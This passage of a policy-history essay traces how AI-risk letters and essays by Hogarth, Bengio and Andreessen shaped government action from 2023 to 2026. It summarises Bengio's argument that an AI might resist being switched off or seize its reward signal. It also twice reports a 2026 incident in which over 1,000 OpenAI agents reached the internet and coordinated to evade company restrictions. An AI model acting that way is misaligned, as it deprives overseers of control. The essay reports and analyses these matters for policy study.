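The executive order was long and mostly covered subjects other than extinction, such as discrimination, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its main rule for frontier labs required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to inform the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. No model known at the time had used that much computation. The order didn't require a licence or a pause. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

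At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. The countries agreed to keep meeting and to support a scientific report, which Bengio later led.

Meanwhile the labs kept training. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Anthropic released a new model in July, the same month Musk introduced his company, xAI. Only OpenAI appeared to do what the letter had asked, and its normal schedule is a better explanation, since it had only just released GPT-4. Altman told the senators that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he said in the same answer that the letter had the wrong frame.

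### What moved the officials

Governments may instead have been responding to the technology itself. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the spring officials could try it for themselves. When Biden signed the order, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned about voice cloning. Reed added that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed was promoting a new policy and may have chosen these details because they made a good story, but he did not credit an open letter in this account. The White House had also published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT and both letters came out.

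The order and the pause letter's longer list of requests both cover watermarking and the tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters. But Mitchell and her colleagues had suggested watermarking two years earlier, and the order's most distinctive detail, the 10^26 threshold, appears in neither letter. The July commitments applied mainly to models more powerful than those already available, including GPT-4, and the pause letter used similar wording. But GPT-4 was then the strongest model on the market, and anyone drawing a line that summer would probably have drawn it there. The letter may have influenced these rules, but the similar wording isn't enough to show that it did.

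The evidence of influence is stronger in Britain. On 29 March, the day the newspapers reported the pause letter, Sunak's government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" and mentioned existential risk only in passing. By then ChatGPT had been out for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks. Two months later Sunak was discussing existential threats with lab heads. After the extinction statement appeared, he said that people would be concerned by such reports and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, though he added that Britain would not rush to regulate.

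The statement can't have introduced Downing Street to the risk of extinction, because Downing Street's joint statement with the lab heads came six days earlier. Lazar and colleagues noted on the day of publication that both Downing Street and a White House document had already raised that risk. The pause letter and what the lab heads told Sunak in person both came early enough to have contributed, though Sunak probably gave more weight to the meeting than to the letter.

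Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also read out the extinction sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. Her speech is evidence that the statement changed how she described the problem, but not that it produced the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The language caught on less well in Washington. Harris made the critics' argument about present harms in a speech in London on the first day of the summit, asking whether it isn't existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

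Governments would still have responded to ChatGPT without the letters, but perhaps to different problems. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the service on 31 March over its handling of personal data, and popular new products tend to provoke that kind of response by themselves. ChatGPT alone is a weaker explanation for a summit about catastrophic risks from models that didn't yet exist. Someone had to persuade politicians that the next models might be much more dangerous, and the letters were part of that effort.

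### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute made a more radical demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

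*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories from well outside the field. They include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; several religious leaders; and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, but the three lab heads who had endorsed the 2023 statement were not among the prominent names. The total number of signatories later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

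Bommasani complained that there was no consensus process, so it isn't clear who would decide that the conditions had been met. The signatories also describe the demand differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and sees no need for the text to specify a policy. This vagueness probably helped attract such varied signatories, but it also gives legislators little wording to use in a bill.

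Campaigners copied the prohibition and both conditions almost word for word in a clause of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which trade unions and Christian groups endorsed in March. *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the clause. The institute is one of the declaration's backers, so the match is little evidence that the institute has influenced anyone else.

A bill introduced the same month is better evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with the warnings of experts and industry leaders and cites both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. Sanders had also quoted the pause letter in an opinion article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, so he demonstrably used these texts. The remedy, a halt to building data centres, was his own. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*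 (2026), WRTV judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban, and it defines superintelligence more broadly. The definition in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might include some models already on sale.

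*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, doesn't mention the 2025 statement. It cites AI companies' past promises to stop if their models became unsafe, and an incident disclosed in July in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions. These explain the bill's timing better than the statement, which was eleven months old. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

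A similar British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also has poor prospects. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. In late September, ControlAI's Miotti (2026) was still urging governments to act, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. By then Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, had moved to more concrete demands in *Statement*, including licences before development and criminal liability for executives. No country had enacted the prohibition by early December 2026.

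All three texts easily drew attention. The extinction statement also affected the framing of the debate, most clearly in London and Brussels. The texts' effect on rules is much less certain, because the measures of 2023 had other plausible causes and the bills that cite or resemble the letters have not passed. There is no good evidence that any of the three changed a decision about AI development. Reiner may be right that the pause letter made some companies a little more careful, but no lab had announced a pause by September 2023, when the proposed six months ended.

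## Two writers who were given public roles, Ian Hogarth and Yoshua Bengio

Two people who warned about AI in the spring of 2023 were working for the British government by the end of that year. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, became chair of its AI taskforce two months after publishing an essay against the race to build ever more powerful systems. Bengio, who had signed both open letters and written several essays on how AI might escape human control, became chair of an international scientific report. Officials said they chose the two men for their reputation, experience and contacts, and didn't mention the essays. Both offices produced useful work, but neither had the power to do most of what its holder had called for in his writing.

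### Hogarth's essay

The *Financial Times* published Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* on 13 April 2023. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a system that learns by itself, understands its surroundings and can transform the world. Researchers usually call this AGI, but he thought the three-letter abbreviation hid how much was at stake. A Longreads post of the same title (2023) quotes his warning of "a force beyond our control or understanding" that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

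Hogarth's argument was mostly about competition. A few companies were racing to build such a system, and none could stop alone without falling behind. The computing power behind the largest models had grown about a hundred-million-fold in ten years. The companies couldn't fully explain how their models worked, and they had far more staff making the models stronger than keeping them under control. Hogarth thought it wrong for private firms to make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

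Hogarth disclosed that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He wrote that 42% of its team had worked on alignment in 2021, but that it was locked in the same race as the other AI companies. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or on narrow uses of AI, but would stop investing in those that sped up the race.

Hogarth wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading labs into a single organisation like CERN. In the version he called "the Island", researchers would work on God-like AI only inside a highly secure, isolated facility. Every other attempt would be illegal, and no system could be released commercially until it was provably safe. He also suggested that, in the near term, legislators question lab leaders under oath about their timelines and the security problems they had found, with independent experts there to cross-examine them. But he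 expected that governments would take the danger seriously only after a catastrophe.

### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, but the essay can't have created the job. In March, ministers had already announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They committed the initial £100 million on 24 April, eleven days after the essay, which is very little time for a government to arrange that much funding.

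The taskforce's purpose changed that spring. In April ministers talked mainly about building British capability and spreading the technology through the economy. By June, safety research ahead of the Bletchley summit had become a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The essay may have contributed, but so may the open letters and Sunak's meeting with the lab heads in May.

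Hogarth's investments were an obvious problem for someone who would be negotiating with AI companies. The terms, set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, were fairly strict:

- He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 value, so that he gained nothing from what happened after his appointment. He also sold his stake in a fourth company, Faculty, although it was outside the taskforce's scope.
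- He arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.
- He stayed out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and agreed not to pass on confidential information.
- He remained a partner at Plural, the venture capital fund he had co-founded, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope.

Hogarth did the work without pay, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He told the magazine that the taskforce would focus on near-term risks such as cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens, although his essay had been about superintelligence.

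The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that month that the government would keep funding at the same level until the end of the decade. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) quotes Hogarth as insisting that its focus "from the start has been on security". This slightly simplifies the history, because Matt Clifford, the investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, had told the same MPs in 2023 that bias was a safety risk. He described a demonstration by the institute in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

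The institute has outlasted the department that founded it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Hogarth's listed term ran to 9 December 2025. Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute's research programme, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

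### What the institute can require

The institute can't require anything of an AI company. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* originally gave it the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation, which other bodies would have to carry out. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to demand access to models or to restrict or halt a release.

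In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute thought might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He replied that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and he referred to powers in sectoral laws (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government had given much the same reply in October 2025 to a question in the House of Lords about giving the institute binding functions (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

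Voluntary access has nevertheless worked fairly well. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised "early or priority access" to their models, though Hogarth declined to tell TIME what the government had secured. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to another of Narayan's answers on Parallel Parliament. In July he told MPs that companies including Google DeepMind were already giving it recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

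Companies have good reasons to cooperate with the institute. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private firms don't know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them adequately, so the institute offers expertise they lack. A refusal might also encourage Parliament to legislate. But Clifford said of the testing agreement nine companies made at Bletchley that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". A company that disagrees with the institute's findings can still release its model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who wants international principles first, had not introduced a bill to change this by early December 2026.

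### What Bengio wrote

In April 2023 Bengio (2023) explained on his blog why he had signed the pause letter. In May he published *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which is laid out almost like a proof and starts from two assumptions. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match human intelligence. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could read far more and share what it learned with its copies. If both are true, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals by itself. Such a system could be catastrophic unless its goals reliably included human wellbeing.

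Bengio then described how this might happen. Somebody might deliberately build a destructive system. A system with a harmless goal might try to stay switched on and acquire resources because doing so helped it reach that goal, and it might resist anyone who interfered. A system might also learn to control its own reward signal, and then try to stop humans from taking that control away. Competition among AI systems could favour the more selfish ones.

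The argument shows that rogue AI is possible if its assumptions hold, but not how likely it is or when it might come. LeCun rejects an important step, since he thinks that a drive for self-preservation or dominance doesn't come with intelligence and that engineers can choose their systems' goals. Bengio favored precaution in the face of such uncertainty. In another essay that May, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, he suggested a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4. Developers could instead build AI that helps people understand the world without acting in it.

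*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, was more practical. Bengio and Hinton were the first two of its 25 authors, who had released a first version a week before the Bletchley summit. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and contrasted the new US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

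Besides licensing and a third of research budgets for safety, they asked for compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for outside auditors before release. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that their system is safe, so that regulators would not have to show that it is dangerous. Governments would write rules that took effect automatically when models reached particular capabilities, and be ready to halt development if necessary. These requests are much easier to check than the ones in the blog posts.

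### A report that could not recommend anything

Britain gave Bengio a narrow mandate for the scientific report that resulted from the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), he was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, without making policy or regulatory recommendations. Participating countries would nominate an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

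The work, now called the International AI Safety Report, has appeared regularly:

- May 2024: an interim edition, just before the Seoul summit.
- January 2025: the first full edition, before the Paris summit, with 96 experts contributing.
- October and November 2025: two short updates, because a yearly report was too slow for the field.
- February 2026: the second full edition, before the summit in India, with more than 100 experts. The United States, which had supported the previous edition, declined to endorse this one.

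Governments have paid attention to Bengio's report. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, predicted in a government press release that the interim edition would play "a substantial role informing our discussions" in Seoul, but she had commissioned it and was speaking before the summit. When the UK government announced the advisory panel, it had also expected the report to inform policy around the world. Better evidence comes from Singapore, whose government hosted a conference in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, the *Singapore Consensus*, names the report as its starting point. The report has therefore influenced a research agenda, but no law or order is known to rest mainly on its findings. It is unlikely to lead to one quickly, because it is not allowed to recommend laws.

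### Did the essays win the appointments?

Announcing Hogarth's appointment, Sunak called him "one of the leading figures in UK tech". The UK government cited his annual *State of AI* report, which he had co-written since 2018, his start-ups, his visiting professorship at University College London and his connections across the AI sector. It didn't mention the *Financial Times* essay. The omission is weak evidence that the essay played no part in the appointment, because Sunak was courting AI companies and had no reason to publicise that his new chair wanted to merge them into a public laboratory.

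The essay probably made Hogarth stand out among well-connected candidates, but is unlikely to have been enough by itself. It spread widely in April, so anyone in Downing Street looking for a chair in May could have read it. But he had been writing on the subject for years, including a 2018 essay, *AI Nationalism*, about how governments would compete over the technology. Many people with fewer contacts also published warnings that spring and were not chosen to lead a taskforce.

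Officials involved in Bengio's appointment have testified about it. Six days after the summit, Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Hogarth had built an advisory board, "which was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Clifford mentioned the Turing Award, and said they had wanted Bengio partly because he "saw the urgency" and could commit to finishing before the next summit. Neither official mentioned an essay in these answers. Their account deserves some weight, because they were describing events of the previous few months and had little to gain from leaving an essay out. Bengio also had experience of such work, as he had co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI since 2019.

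His public warnings may still have mattered indirectly. LeCun has the same prize, but Britain probably wouldn't have asked someone so dismissive of the danger to chair a report on the risks of advanced AI. The opinions Bengio had expressed in essays, letters and testimony to the US Senate probably made him a suitable choice among those the prize made eligible. Hogarth may have wanted him on the board for the same reason.

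Clifford told MPs that the UN's climate panel had inspired the idea for the report. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for a similar panel on AI in the *Financial Times* on 19 October 2023, a week before Sunak announced his plan. Their article probably appeared too late to be the source of the plan, but it shows that the proposal was already circulating without Bengio's help.

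### What they asked for and what they got

Hogarth got the research he had asked for, but not the slowdown. The AI Security Institute tests models before release, lists more than £15 million in grants for work on solutions, and runs joint projects with the labs, including a partnership with Google DeepMind on alignment. There is no CERN for AI and no ban on building God-like AI outside one, and the institute can't make lab leaders testify under oath. As chair of a body that relied on the labs' goodwill, Hogarth was in a poor position to campaign against their race.

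Bengio's public role restricted him more openly. In the report, he could describe the evidence for licensing frontier models but couldn't call for it. He also had to include colleagues who disagreed with him, and the interim edition recorded that experts were divided on how likely a loss of control was. He continued to argue for policies in his own name, including an AI safety bill in California.

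Another role brought Bengio closer to what he had asked for. From 2024 he helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps signatories comply with the AI Act, which carries fines. Its safety chapter covers outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which the *Science* article had asked for. But EU negotiators had already agreed in December 2023 that the Act would require evaluations and incident reports for the most powerful models, and Bengio was one of several chairs, so little of the chapter can be credited to his article.

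## Marc Andreessen's essays and the turn against AI regulation in the United States

In 2025 the US government did much of what the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had publicly sought since 2023. It revoked Biden's executive order on AI, adopted a plan to help the industry grow faster, and began trying to overturn state AI laws. Andreessen held no official post comparable to Hogarth's or Bengio's. But the party that won the 2024 election already agreed with him about regulation, and his firm had a lot of money to spend on politics and a former partner in the White House. His essays probably gave this coalition some of its arguments and vocabulary, but the main decisions would probably have been much the same without them.

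### From an essay to a political programme

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which owns stakes in many AI start-ups. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

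In the essay he described AI as a computer program that people own and control, like any other. He expected it to give every child a patient tutor, speed up science and economic growth, and even reduce deaths in war. He regarded the fear of AI as a moral panic, like earlier ones about cars and radio, and answered five common worries:

- AI will kill everyone. Andreessen called this a category error. AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.
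- AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation. He thought the cure would be worse, because any system for restricting what AI can say tends to grow into general censorship.
- AI will take all the jobs. He replied that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and this creates new jobs.
- AI will make inequality much worse. The owners of a technology earn the most by selling it to everybody, so he expected most of the benefit to go to customers.
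- AI will help bad people do bad things. This was the only worry he shared, and he thought that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it.

Andreessen's greatest fear was that China would win the AI race. He wanted AI companies of every size to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", and he opposed regulatory barriers to open-source AI and legal protection for large companies against smaller ones. He also wanted governments to help use AI for defence against criminals and hostile states.

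In the best-known part of the essay, Andreessen divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms the economist Bruce Yandle coined in the 1980s. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, many Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists truly fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He also counted people with paid jobs in AI safety as bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger.

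*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order. It is a long series of short declarations, most beginning "We believe", and it asks for hardly any specific policies. Andreessen wrote that a campaign against technology had used names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and he blamed the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power. He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

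In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz turned these opinions into a plan for elections. They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups, which they called "Little Tech", and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party or any other issue. Their complaints went beyond AI to include the treatment of cryptocurrency companies, obstacles to selling start-ups to larger firms, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (the rise in value of assets the owner hasn't sold), which they wrote would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. Eleven days later they discussed the agenda in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), and announced that they would support Trump.

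### Replies to Andreessen

The theory of Baptists and bootleggers describes a real danger, but it can't show whether a particular law is good. Andreessen conceded this and said the arguments had to be answered on their merits. The theory also applies to people who oppose regulation, since his firm, a16z, gains when AI start-ups face few rules. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, complained that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own.

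Later events fit the theory only partly. Altman's request for licences in May 2023 was what a bootlegger would ask for. But by March 2025, Google and OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Large companies sometimes lobby for rules that hurt their rivals and sometimes for fewer rules, and the theory doesn't predict which they will choose.

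Andreessen's claim that delaying AI leads to deaths is partly right. If AI produces a cure a year later than it could have, people will die in that year who might have lived. But a rule about frontier models need not delay medical AI, and the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would not have covered most AI research. Andreessen also assumed that faster development adds no danger. If it might add some, the lives lost to delay have to be weighed against those that extra caution might save.

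About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent all of these deaths, a safety rule that delayed this by a year would result in up to 60 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion. By this rough calculation, the rule prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

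The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would normally lower the threshold further. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends leaving them out and weighs the risk to the eight billion people alive today against the lives AI could save or improve. This is a more careful argument for speed than Andreessen's because it takes the risk into account. People who think the risk is close to zero, or that no rule would reduce it, will still oppose the delay.

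The weakest part of Andreessen's case is his claim that the risk is zero because AI isn't alive. A chess program plays to win without being alive. Bengio had explained a month earlier how a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and his argument doesn't require the system to be alive or to hate anyone. The OpenAI agents that evaded the company's restrictions in 2026 weren't alive either. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen dismissed AI's dangers by calling it mere code, even though he called it "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits.

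Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what evidence would prove the pessimists wrong, since few of them had offered a clear test in 2023. His argument about jobs is also fairly standard economics, and even Jacobs found parts of it effective. That argument is less reassuring if AI can also do the new jobs.

Other critics objected to the tone. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused Andreessen of attacking a strawman, because few people oppose technology itself. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) took most of the text seriously but said he went too far near the end.

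### What the government did in 2025

Four decisions match what Andreessen and his firm wanted:

- 20 January: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI.
- 23 January: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It also commissioned an action plan within 180 days.
- 23 July: The White House published that plan.
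- 11 December: Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.

The essays had the least influence on the first decision, the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, about a month after Biden signed it and seven months before Andreessen endorsed Trump. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records the revocation as item (ggg) in one section of another order. That section revoked dozens of Biden's orders on all kinds of subjects, so Trump didn't need the essays as a reason to include the one on AI.

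The Action Plan can be compared with a16z's views in more detail, because the firm had sent the White House a formal list of requests. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, asked the government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how companies develop models. They wanted Washington, not the states, to lead on model regulation. They also asked for support for open-source AI, confirmation that copyright law lets developers train on protected work, and a national institute that would give start-ups access to computing power. As a precedent for the institute, they cited the federally funded centre in Illinois where Andreessen had helped write the Mosaic browser.

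The firm got much of what it wanted. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) promises to remove "red tape", review the previous administration's investigations of AI companies, and encourage open models. It proposes improving the market for computing power and expanding an existing research programme instead of creating a new institute. It does not address copyright. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, but also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

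The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), went further, after the Senate had refused to block state laws itself. A president can't simply cancel a state's law, so the order works indirectly:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money.
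- Other agencies consider making some of their grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
- Federal regulators consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- White House advisers draft a bill for Congress that would establish a single national policy, leaving alone state laws on subjects such as child safety.

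The following week a16z offered Congress its own proposals for federal rules, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

### How closely the wording matches

| Subject | Andreessen or his firm | Government | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | "absolute global dominance" (June 2023) | "global AI dominance" (January 2025 order) | Weak. Trump was promising "energy dominance" in 2017 |
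| Bias | "partisan social engineers" (June 2023) | "engineered social agendas" (January 2025 order) | Moderate. Many conservatives made similar complaints |
| Open models | "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever" (June 2023) | "a supportive environment for open models" (Action Plan) | Weak on wording, better on substance |
| State laws | "a state-by-state patchwork" (February 2025) | "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (December 2025 order) | Weak. "Patchwork" is a lobbyists' standard term |
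| Control | AI is "controlled by people" (June 2023) | Its inner workings are "poorly understood" (Action Plan) | None. The texts disagree |

The phrase about a patchwork comes from Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The December order adds that the patchwork is especially hard on start-ups, the firm's usual complaint. But neither that order nor the January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions bootleggers, Little Tech or regulatory capture, the essays' most characteristic terms.

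Vice President JD Vance came closer to the essay in a speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He made the bootlegger argument, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He had made much the same point at a Senate hearing in July 2024, a year after the essay. But Vance was a former venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund, so he could have learned the argument from the essay, from a conversation or from almost anyone else in venture capital.

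If Andreessen's essays influenced the substance of policy, they most likely did so on open models, because officials disagreed about them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American research. Andreessen had asked for this support in 2023, and his firm asked again in 2025. But Zuckerberg had also argued for open models, and Biden's Commerce Department had already recommended against restricting them for the time being.

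### Money and appointments

Horowitz announced in December 2023 that a16z would start supporting political candidates. By the following July, the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees, according to Karpf's *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). Most of this went to Fairshake, a committee that promotes the cryptocurrency industry's interests and spent $10 million against one Democrat, Katie Porter. Andreessen and Horowitz also both donated to groups supporting Trump's campaign.

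After the election, people close to Andreessen took government jobs. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, another partner, became head of the federal government's personnel office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist from outside the firm, became special adviser for AI and crypto, and both of the 2025 orders gave that adviser a role in carrying them out. Sacks was also one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* reports that Trump launched the plan at an event co-hosted by the *All-In* podcast. Sacks was one of the podcast's hosts. Andreessen said he spent about half his time at Trump's Florida home in the weeks after the election.

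Andreessen was one of many people whose advice reached the White House. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, helped to draft the Action Plan and had been writing a newsletter on AI policy. More than 10,000 people and organisations answered the government's request for ideas, and CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* finds that the plan includes many of their recommendations. The endorsements collected in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) include those of Chevron and the soft-drinks industry's trade association, which wanted fewer rules for business regardless of Andreessen's arguments.

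In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched too late to have influenced the Action Plan, but the prospect of its money may have encouraged politicians to support the December order.

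*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of the super PAC's spending. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June, but thought the spending had drawn attention to AI. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, while its network reported $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties.

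The industry did poorly in the November elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Molly White, who counted AI and cryptocurrency committees together in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that they had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. They did much better in safe seats, where White thinks their candidates would have won anyway. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. Republicans did badly overall, so the defeats don't prove that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money.

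### How much the essays added

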